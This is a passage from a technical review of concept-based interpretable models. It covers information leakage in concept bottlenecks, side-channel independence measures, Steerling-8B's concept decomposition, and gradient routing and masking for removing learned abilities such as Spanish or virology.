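This code adds little to the loss on the signal's output. With cross-entropy, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 for an output of 0.9 and −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357 for an output of 0.7. If the two species are equally common, the average is 0.231, which is 0.126 more than if both outputs were 0.9. But the code can reduce the task loss from ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss from guessing between two species, to nearly zero. It therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 5.5. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds.

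A larger λ doesn't necessarily stop this, because the network can use outputs of 0.99 and 0.97 instead of 0.9 and 0.7. Their average loss is only 0.010 higher than that of two outputs of 0.99, so the code would still reduce the total loss for any λ below about 68. The label predictor would need large weights to exploit such a small gap between probabilities. But many bottleneck models pass on *logits*, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The logits of 0.99 and 0.97 differ by 1.12, almost as much as the 1.35 between those of 0.9 and 0.7.

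The second stage of Ye and Cui's experiment also used joint training, combining the next-token loss with the position loss. Their flags could therefore have carried information beyond the five labelled features. If so, changing a flag's value might change the output by disturbing that extra information, which would complicate any test of the flags.

### Leakage as a difference in mutual information

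Researchers call the extra information in a concept unit *leakage*. They measure it with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B on average. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the unit's output and y the correct answer. The two main kinds are

- task leakage: I(ĉᵢ; y) is greater than I(cᵢ; y)
- inter-concept leakage: I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) is greater than I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

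A unit has task leakage if its output reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Two units have inter-concept leakage if their outputs reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. Some overlap is normal, since a bird with black wings is more likely to have a black tail. Both definitions subtract this normal overlap.

To compare different networks, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn these differences into scores between 0 and 1:

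CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

H is the uncertainty in a quantity. The scores for a whole network are averages over concepts or pairs of concepts. In the crow and blackbird example, the true concept provides no information about the species, because both have black wings. The unit's output provides one bit, which is all the uncertainty about the species, so the task leakage score is 1.

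*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines inter-concept leakage by comparing a unit's output with the true value of another concept rather than with another unit's output. The two definitions can give different results. If poor lighting lowers the outputs of two units, each output will carry information about the other, even if neither carries information about the true value of the other's concept.

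*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(y; x | c) > 0, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the true concepts don't. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same quantity to measure how incomplete a set of concepts is. This quantity measures how much a network could gain from leakage, whereas Parisini and colleagues' score measures how much extra information the network's units actually hold.

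Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and compared each label predictor with one trained on true concepts. The λ = 0.1 predictor matched it, but the λ = 0.01 predictor scored 67 points lower because it had learned to use information in the predicted concepts that the true ones don't contain.

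Across eight datasets, task leakage scores correlated with this kind of drop, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and raising λ reduced it less in networks that passed on logits. Both results fit the arithmetic above.

### When a low score means that the network bypasses its concepts

A network can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for four architectures that sorted pictures of imaginary robots into two types, using concepts such as head shape.

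They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) and three variants. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) uses a vector for each concept instead of a single number. *ProbCBM* uses a probability distribution over vectors. *ECBM*, an energy-based model, predicts the robot's type directly from the picture, but switches to predicting it from the concepts when someone corrects one.

The researchers also tested how much each network relied on information beyond its concepts. They rounded its concept predictions to "present" or "absent" and fed the rounded values back as if a person had supplied them. No concept changed, so any loss of accuracy had to come from losing the other information. They did this only for robots whose predicted type was sensitive to the concepts.

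| Architecture | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM's leakage score is near zero because its initial prediction bypasses the concepts, so training does little to push extra information into them. It still lost 6 points when its predictions had to use the concepts.

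The CBM shows the opposite mismatch. Its concept outputs contained some extra information about the robot's type, but rounding them made no difference to its accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues had trained its label predictor on true concepts, so it could not have learned a hidden code. The extra information probably arose because the concept predictor was more confident about some robots than others. The score detects information in a unit whether or not later layers use it.

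The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the CEM and ProbCBM could easily change places in another run. ECBM's much lower score is less likely to be due to chance, since its design explains it.

### The case against leakage

The main objection is that people can no longer understand or correct a network through its concepts. Parisini and colleagues imagine a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the network might store clues about that in the unit for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly erase those clues.

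Early studies found two ways a unit can be accurate without representing only its concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examines which parts of an X-ray or bird photo affect each concept prediction. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, it showed that a unit can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the picture. In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can use the extra information in probabilities and logits.

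*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the direction of the concept loss. An ordinary bottleneck model learns to predict the concept from its representation. This ensures that the representation contains the concept, but doesn't keep other information out. The paper's *Minimal CBMs* also predict the representation from the concept. In the bird example, the best guess for a unit's value given "black wings" is 0.8, which is wrong by 0.1 for both species. Penalising this error pushes the two values together, so the unit's value no longer distinguishes the species.

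Skirzyński and colleagues found signs of heavy leakage on real photos of 25 bird species. They compared two bottleneck models, one trained on human concept labels and the other on scores from CLIP. When they replaced all predicted concepts with true ones, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for the model with human labels but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for the model with CLIP scores. Most of the CLIP model's accuracy therefore seems to have come from something other than the listed concepts.

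That test may exaggerate the effect. To mark a concept as present or absent, the researchers set its score near the top or bottom of its usual range, and the label predictor had probably never seen so many extreme scores at once. The figures also come from a single run. On photos of skin lesions, the same change lowered the result for the model with CLIP scores only slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%, but correcting some of the concepts lowered it to about 60%.

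### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If the set lacks "scales", a network that uses only the concepts in it may be unable to recognise reptiles. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* likewise accepts that controlled task leakage can be useful, but says that inter-concept leakage is always undesirable.

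Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage *benign* if the representation contains what the listed concepts leave out and keeps this extra information separate from the concepts. Each concept's contribution to the answer must stay in a part that people can change without destroying the rest.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss to joint training, the task loss computed after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. This is a form of label injection. The concept loss trains the network to predict the concepts, and the added loss trains the label predictor to use them.

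The main test used bird photos with only 22 concepts. A network with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. The larger network also improved when it received the true concepts, so it still used them despite the extra units.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each label predictor used for each species. On average, the network with extra units shared 4.31 of the five with the independent bottleneck model. Two independent bottleneck models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

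This is good evidence that injecting labels made the label predictor use the concepts, but weaker evidence that the larger network reaches its answers the same way as the bottleneck model. Hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that those units contributed a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the concern that leaked information may include shortcuts, on the grounds that shortcuts affect all neural networks. A user who sees only the concepts still can't tell whether the rest of the answer came from the bird or from the water in the background.

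Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but used the added loss while overwriting 22 of its units with true concepts during training. The network learned to read those units, responding correctly when someone set them by hand. It also learned to write to them, so that its own values for the units reflected the concepts. Given one picture with a concept and one without it, the matching unit was higher for the first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

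This could happen because, once the label predictor uses a unit as an indicator of black wings, the gradient of its prediction with respect to that unit (∂ŷ/∂c) is no longer zero. Training on the ordinary task loss then pushes earlier layers to encode information about black wings in that unit. The first stage of Ye and Cui's experiment couldn't have this effect, because the injected labels replaced the flags at every layer and blocked the gradient to the weights that would otherwise have produced them.

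## Concept models with a second channel around the concepts

A network that uses only its labelled concepts can't distinguish classes that share the same concepts, which limits its accuracy. The networks in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorted pictures into ten kinds of clothing using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share the same concepts, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Even with perfect concept labels, a network can only guess within each of these groups, so at best it correctly classifies all pictures of the other four kinds and a third of the pictures of these six, or 60% overall.

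An ordinary bottleneck model scored 91.2% on this task, which it could only do through leakage. The usual alternative is to give the extra information its own path, a *side channel* that carries unlabelled activations from the input to the label predictor, which also receives the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 unlabelled units were one example. In the clothing task, Kalampalikis and colleagues designed a network that scored 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, almost the same as an ordinary classifier (92.7%).

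The side channel also removes the guarantee that a model's concepts determine its output. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretable models should meet this condition. If a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer. A bottleneck model without a side channel meets the condition by design. With a side channel, two pictures with identical concepts can get different answers, and the label predictor might not use the concepts at all. Measuring how much it depends on them therefore requires testing the trained network.

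### Two ways to run the same network

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe many such designs with one general model. From the input x, one part of the network predicts the concepts c and another computes the side channel z. The label predictor then uses both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum covers all possible values of c and z. In many networks, each input gives a single value of each, so the sum has only one term.

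In one design, the side channel produces a logical rule for each input, and the network applies that rule to the concepts. Debot and Marra point out that the concepts could still have no effect on the answer, because the side channel could produce a rule that is always true.

They run each trained network in two modes. *Default mode* is normal operation. *Bottleneck mode* replaces p(z | x) with p(z), which is the same for every input, so the network's answers can differ between inputs only because of the concepts. The replacement can be an average over the training data or a value learned during training.

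The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off. If the answers match on 600 of 1,000 test pictures, the score is 60%.

Bottleneck mode keeps everything in the concept units, so the score would count any information leaked into them as part of the concepts. Debot and Marra limited this problem by rounding each concept to "present" or "absent" and preventing the task loss from changing the concept predictor.

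### What the score can and can't show

For a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, based on Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality says that the chance of the measured score being wrong by at least ε is no more than 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The interval should therefore be about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would need about 4,600 examples. With 1,000 examples, the usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval, but still plus or minus 3 points.

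The score also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a network classifies people in photos as young or not young, and outputs "young" for 80% of the photos. If its label predictor doesn't use the concepts, bottleneck mode outputs the same label for every photo. If that label is "young", the two modes agree 80% of the time, even though the concepts have no effect.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by calculating (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In this example, chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero. Chance agreement depends on how often each answer occurs, so reporting kappa beside the SIS would make scores on different tasks easier to compare.

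Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the network follows its concepts in default mode. A side channel that copies the concepts is a counterexample to Debot and Marra's argument that reducing reliance on the side channel also ensures that the network uses the concepts. Suppose a concept c is 1 or −1, the side channel z copies it, and the network answers "yes" whenever 10c + 15z is positive. Bottleneck mode replaces z with its average, zero. The total keeps the same sign, so the SIS is 100%. Now suppose the network wrongly predicts c = 1 and someone corrects c to −1. The side channel is still 1, so the total is −10 + 15 = 5 and the answer remains "yes".

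This network resembles the invented network B with the roles reversed, because the concepts are a working backup that the side channel overrides. Detecting this backup requires changing the concepts while holding the side channel fixed, and also changing the side channel while holding the concepts fixed.

Measuring only the information in the concepts can be even more misleading. Debot and Marra discuss an older measure, the *concept completeness score*, which estimates how much of the information about the answer is in the concepts. They describe a network that gives all its weight to one side-channel unit, which contains only information that is also in the concepts. This network gets a perfect completeness score even though no concept affects its answer.

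### Penalising disagreement between the modes

Debot and Marra also use the two modes to train networks to rely less on the side channel. Training maximises

log p(y | c, x) + α · log p(c | x) − β · D

The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts. D measures how much the answer probabilities differ between the two modes, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty compares probabilities rather than final answers, so it can detect differences that the SIS misses. But it would hardly detect the copied concept above, because the probability of "yes" is above 99.99% in both modes.

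They tested several designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photos, and the networks used other attributes, such as grey hair, to predict whether a person was young, male or attractive. These attributes don't fully determine the answers. In the other task, the networks added two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits, which are enough to determine the sum.

Debot and Marra plot the SIS values. Without the penalty, the most accurate networks had low SIS values, even on the addition task, where a side channel wasn't needed. With the penalty, networks with multilayer label predictors reached high accuracy and high SIS values on addition. On CelebA, the penalty raised SIS values but lowered accuracy by an amount that depended on β. For a network with a linear label predictor, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

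Many of that linear network's largest weights were originally on side-channel units. With the penalty, its largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair. This fits the higher scores but is weak evidence by itself, because a weight can be ten times smaller and the activation it multiplies ten times larger without changing the network's output. Stronger evidence is that networks trained with the penalty also improved more when the researchers corrected their concept values.

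Some of the apparent rise in SIS may come from how the researchers turned off the side channel. Networks trained with the penalty learned a replacement value for z, while deterministic networks trained without the penalty received the average of their training activations. A label predictor may never have received an input like that average during training, so its predictions could change for reasons unrelated to how much it normally relies on the side channel. The comparison would be fairer if the networks trained without the penalty also learned a replacement value, with all their other weights frozen.

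The addition task also shows that networks can need a side channel even when the concepts contain all the necessary information. Debot and Marra explain this with two concepts and a label that is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate "yes" from "no". A side channel can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", which a linear label predictor can then add. Linear networks on the addition task therefore could not achieve both high accuracy and a high SIS. A low SIS may mean that important concepts are missing, that the label predictor is too simple to combine them, or that training never discouraged use of the side channel.

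### Turning off the side channel during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler method in their design, called CREAM. During training, they drop the whole side channel with probability p, so the label predictor sometimes has to answer from the concepts alone. On average, it therefore trains on

p · (loss without the side channel) + (1 − p) · (loss with it)

The first term rewards the network for using the concepts, but the second still rewards it for using the side channel whenever it is available. Dropout can therefore teach the network to do the task from the concepts without making it stop using the side channel. The same is true of Gao and colleagues' training on a mixture of texts with and without web domains, where the domains are the side channel.

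The results fit this reasoning. Even when Kalampalikis and colleagues dropped the side channel 99% of the time, CREAM remained about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on the clothing task with eight concepts, so it must still have used the side channel. When Debot and Marra tried whole-channel dropout on CelebA, it raised the SIS only as long as accuracy didn't suffer, and by less than their own penalty did. Their penalty can raise the SIS further because it directly penalizes any difference the side channel makes.

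Kalampalikis and colleagues measured how much the trained networks relied on each channel by shuffling that channel's values between test pictures. The last column gives a second measure, *concept channel importance* (CCI).

| Task | Accuracy when trained without a side channel | Accuracy when trained with one | Drop after shuffling the side channel | Drop after shuffling the concepts | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
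| Clothing, 8 concepts | 57.1% | 92.4% | 35 points | 59 points | 0.80 |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.3% | 92.4% | 3 points | 72 points | 0.94 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 71.1% | 72.9% | 1 point | 72 points | 0.96 |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 80.7% | 80.9% | 1 point | 30 points | 0.92 |

In the first task, accuracy fell to about 57% when the side channel was shuffled, the same as for a network that never had one. This suggests that the side channel mainly separated items with the same concepts. If it had also distinguished shirts from shoes, shuffling it would have given the network false information about that distinction, and accuracy should have fallen further. The side-channel activations also support this, since they varied greatly for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify.

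For the second task, the researchers added three concepts for the seasons, which made the set complete. The network then hardly used its side channel. In bird classification, shuffling the concepts reduced accuracy to about 1%, close to guessing among 200 species, so the side channel couldn't replace the concepts.

CCI is harder to interpret. Let v(c) be the reduction in loss from using only the concepts, v(z) the reduction from using only the side channel, and v(c, z) the reduction from using both. CCI gives each channel the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second, then divides the concepts' share by the total:

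CCI = ½ + [v(c) − v(z)] / [2·v(c, z)]

Suppose two networks both have v(c, z) = 1. In the first, the concepts alone achieve 0.6 and the side channel alone achieves 0. In the second, the concepts alone achieve 1 and the side channel alone achieves 0.4. Both have a CCI of 0.8, although the first network needs its side channel for 40% of the improvement and the second doesn't need it at all.

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, where the concepts matter more than the side channel. They suggest dropping the side channel about 80% of the time as a starting point. In their shuffling test, the concepts began to outweigh the side channel at a dropout rate of about 75% with the incomplete set of clothing concepts and about 30% with the complete set.

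They also removed groups of concepts from the bird task. Accuracy barely changed with up to 55% of the concepts removed. With a dropout rate of 10%, CCI fell below the threshold after roughly 40% were removed, whereas with a rate of 80% it stayed above the threshold until about 90% were removed. Accuracy alone would therefore have revealed little of the network's growing reliance on its side channel.

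### A language model with 33,000 labelled concepts

No list of concepts contains everything a language model needs to predict text, so a concept-based language model needs a large side channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes *Steerling-8B*, a model with two side channels. Its developer, Guide Labs, trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, using an automated system to label passages with concepts from a list of over 33,000. Steerling fills in hidden tokens one block of text at a time.

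At each position, the transformer produces a vector h, which an ordinary model passes straight to its output layer. Steerling first divides it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of learned vectors Kᵢ, one for each labelled concept. For each concept i, a small network computes the weight kᵢ, an activation between 0 and 1. The vector û is the same kind of sum over a much larger set of unlabelled units, which Guide Labs calls *unknown concepts*. The *residual*, ε, is what remains after k̂ and û.

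The output layer gives every possible token y a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of h with that token's weights W_y. A dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each logit splits exactly:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the logit of "puppy" is 6. The labelled concepts might contribute 2.5, including 1.8 from "dogs", while the unlabelled units contribute 3 and the residual 0.5.

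This split is exact because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so it would hold even in an untrained model, where kᵢ and Kᵢ are random. Whether the parts mean anything depends on training, which adds three losses to the usual token-prediction loss.

The *concept loss* trains the activations to match the labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the training program first combines the activations k at the hidden positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k). With 30 hidden tokens, an activation of 0.1 at each gives a probability of 96%. The loss therefore doesn't determine where in the passage the concept should be active, or how strongly.

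The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled units to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts. This shrinks the residual by moving its content into the unlabelled units, not into the labelled concepts.

The *independence loss* penalises correlation between k̂ and û, to discourage the unlabelled units from duplicating labelled concepts. It only detects linear relationships. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² have zero correlation, although x determines x². The loss also doesn't cover ε, which could still duplicate labelled concepts. Guide Labs applies dropout to ε during training so that the model relies on it less.

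### When injected labels cancel out

Guide Labs also uses label injection. At the start of training, the program always replaces k̂ with k̂_true, which is computed from the true labels. It later does this with decreasing probability, so the model increasingly uses its own predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents this as a protection against leakage, since training on the task loss can't store extra information in activations that the program has overwritten.

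In the flag experiment, label injection gave later layers a reason to depend on the labels. It has a weaker effect here, because Guide Labs also injects an ideal value for the unlabelled part, h − k̂_true, and does so every time at the start. The output layer then receives

k̂_true + (h − k̂_true) = h

The labels cancel out, so the output layer receives what it would have received in an ordinary model. The output layer can only begin to depend on the labelled part as such once the program uses the model's own predictions for at least one of the parts. Early in training, the injection keeps unreliable predictions away from the output layer, but it doesn't train the layer to use the labels.

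### How much of a prediction do the concepts carry?

Guide Labs measures *concept contribution* as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over predictions on new text. For Steerling-8B it is 0.876. This doesn't mean that labelled concepts carry 87.6% of each prediction, since the formula also counts the unlabelled units. If the labelled concepts contributed 0.1 to a logit, the unlabelled units 7 and the residual 1, the result would be 0.877.

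Because concept contribution uses absolute values, it can also hide contributions that cancel. If the labelled concepts contribute 5, the unlabelled units −5 and the residual 1, the first two cancel and the residual accounts for the entire logit of 1. Concept contribution is still 10/11, or about 0.91.

Guide Labs also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power. Concept contribution rose with computing power, both in models of Steerling's type and in models that predict one token at a time. However, the fitted curve explained only about half of the variation among models of Steerling's type, and it predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, more than the measured 0.876. The models also differed in more than scale, since the concept components made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling. All of these figures come from Guide Labs itself.

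The developer also measured Steerling-8B's concept loss on new text, which was 0.002. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels each passage has, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If all concepts were equally common, a model that ignored the text and always predicted the average frequency would score about 0.0015 with five labels per passage and about 0.004 with 15.

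None of these measures shows whether a unit carries only the concept it is named after. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Lowering its activation by 0.2 changes every logit by exactly −0.2·Kᵢ·W_y, as the split predicts, but someone who relies on the label "sports" will misunderstand why the logit of "he" went down.

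Guide Labs also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each vector Kᵢ promotes match the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77. This rating measures how a unit affects the output, whereas leakage concerns what activates the unit. A unit could promote only words about sport and still respond partly to gender.

To measure how much Steerling depends on its labelled concepts, one would have to remove their information from k̂ and see how much worse the model predicts text. The developer's successful steering doesn't show this, because it adds a concept's vector to the activations in several layers before the split, so the unlabelled units (û) and the residual (ε) can change too. A test of the labelled part alone must hold û and ε fixed. If the program recalculated ε after the removal, ε would cancel the change exactly and the output would stay the same.

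### An outside test on medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes. The model read descriptions of patients and had to identify those who needed urgent attention. In the cases written by a physician, it recognised 47 of 132 emergencies and missed 85.

For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that kind of emergency. They fixed these concepts' activations at each of five values between 0 and 1 and reran the model. Zero worked best, correcting 17 of the 85 misses but losing 25 of the 47 emergencies that the model had recognised. They also set each concept near the top of its range in correctly recognised cases, which corrected 19 misses and lost 24 recognised emergencies. Setting 20 random concepts to zero corrected 26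 and lost 29. The difference between the selected and random concepts was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

Basu and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering is no better than random disturbance. Their results give clinicians no reason to correct Steerling this way. Turning the selected concepts off had almost the same effect as raising them to levels typical of correct recognition, although one would expect opposite effects.

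But the results provide much less evidence about whether Steerling normally uses its concepts. Setting 20 random concepts to zero changed 55 of the 132 answers, although it should rarely matter, since most of the model's more than 33,000 concepts should be inactive in any one text. Afterwards, the model recognised 31% of the emergencies it had missed before and 38% of those it had recognised, so its new answers were barely related to its old ones.

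Random sampling could explain much of this. The researchers generated the original answers by choosing tokens partly at random. They report switching to deterministic generation for some tests of another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but not for Steerling. Even with the same random seed, a tiny change in the probabilities can lead to a different token and then a different answer. In one deterministic test, adding a direction to Qwen's activations corrected 5 of 79 misses and made 5 of 65 correct answers wrong, far fewer changes than in Steerling.

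Running Steerling again with a new random seed and no change to its concepts would show how many answers change by chance. Comparing the probabilities of an urgent and a non-urgent answer before and after each intervention would detect effects too small to change the answer.

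## Confining a feature to one place by masking gradients

Guide Labs penalises Steerling's unlabelled units for duplicating its labelled concepts, but a penalty only discourages copies. Masking gradients is stricter, because it stops labelled examples from changing any weights outside a chosen part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method partly so that developers could delete that part after training, and with it what the network had learned there. Deletion removes an ability only if the rest of the network has no good copy of it, so deletion experiments test for redundant encodings more directly than most.

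### Blocking part of the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient for each weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. Where a layer would normally pass on an activation a, the training program passes on

x = m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a)

The function sg, or *stop-gradient*, returns the value of a but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The two terms therefore add up to a whatever the mask m is, while the gradient ∂x/∂a equals m. The weights that produced a receive the usual gradient through a if m is 1, and none from this example through a if m is 0. The mask can differ between examples, or even between tokens.

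In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5–9 but drew almost the same image for each digit from 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held hardly any information about those digits.

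### California in a single entry

The researchers also trained a language model with 303 million weights and 20 layers from scratch. Wherever the next token was "California", they masked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, the model could learn from these positions only by changing weights that write to the first entry.

After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights aligned with that entry. "California" came first, followed by two variants of it and then "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento". They had not routed any of these other places. Adding a single number to the entry also made the model write about California.

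This shows that related tokens came to use the entry, but not that the model stopped encoding them elsewhere. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar output weights in any language model, so moving California's weights towards the first entry could have moved Oregon's too.

In a larger experiment, on a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on specialist biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The units had been active on all text during training, so the rest of the model had come to rely on them for much more than virology. Briefly retraining the model on web text repaired most of the damage.

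### How one region can absorb a feature

Masking gradients and removing the relevant texts from the training data both require labels. Cloud and colleagues argue that masking has an advantage when some labels are missing, because of an effect they call *absorption*. The reserved region first learns the feature from labelled examples. It then also responds to related unlabelled examples and reduces the model's error on them, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less of the feature.

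Absorption is therefore a claim about dependence. It is the same process as gradient starvation, except that the developer chooses which source gets ahead. The two-layer toy model from earlier shows how strong it could be. Suppose a reserved path and a path through the rest of the network are equally good sources, each starts with a path weight of 0.01, and half of the dog texts have labels. Every dog text trains the reserved path, but only the unlabelled half trains the other. By the time the other path has grown by a factor g, the reserved path has grown by g², and training stops when

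0.01·g² + 0.01·g = 1

This gives g ≈ 9.5, so the rest of the network supplies about 10% of the output and the reserved path about 90%. If the developer had deleted the labelled texts instead, the rest of the network would have learned the whole feature from the unlabelled half. The effect depends on having enough labels. If only a tenth of the dog texts were labelled, the rest of the network would supply about 40% of the output.

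Absorption also requires both paths to be active on the unlabelled texts, since otherwise they don't share an error. Cloud and colleagues tested this with children's stories, where the material to remove was stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing was better than filtering at removing the model's ability to predict forest stories, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. Removal didn't work in a design called DEMix, which has a separate module for each type of text and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the general module, which had to learn them by itself.

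### Three kinds of training text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of absorption so far. Its version of gradient masking, *selective gradient masking*, reserves some attention heads and hidden units in every layer and handles training text in three ways. The first experiment trained a model on English and Spanish, with the aim of making the Spanish removable.

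| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled, in either language | Whole network | All |
| Labelled English | Reserved part set to zero | All except the reserved part |

For text labelled as Spanish, the training program computes all gradients normally, then discards those for weights outside the reserved part. The original method masks activations instead, which also blocks gradients on their way to earlier layers and still lets Spanish text change the weights that carry a layer's results back into the residual stream.

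The reserved part is off for labelled English, so the rest of the network has to learn to predict English without it. This is meant to prevent the problem in the virology experiment.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their GRAM design has a large core that is always on and a small module for each special topic. During training on general stories, they switched on a random module with a set probability. They scored the model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.9 means the ordinary model reaches that loss after 90% of its training.

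When the modules were always off during general training, the core scored 0.98 on general stories without them and 0.87 with one on. When a module was on about half the time, the core scored about 0.93 with or without one. When a module was always on, the core scored 0.79 without one. The models were small, with 26 million weights, but the experiment is unusually direct evidence that a network comes to depend on a part that is always on during training.

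### What unlabelled Spanish taught the rest

Shilov and colleagues trained a bilingual model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They labeled a quarter of the English text and varied how much of the Spanish text they labeled. After training, they set the reserved part to zero and measured the loss on new stories.

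When all the Spanish was labelled, filtering it out worked at least as well as masking. Once any Spanish went unlabelled, masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability. Filtering got worse quickly even when it missed only a little Spanish, whereas masking lost little of its effect with up to 20% unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. Masking also made the model's English slightly worse, about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

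To measure how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million Spanish tokens that were free to change any weight. After they removed the reserved part, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define *leakage* as the ratio of these numbers, here about 0.007. For filtering it is 1 by definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. (This is a different use of the word from leakage in concept models.)

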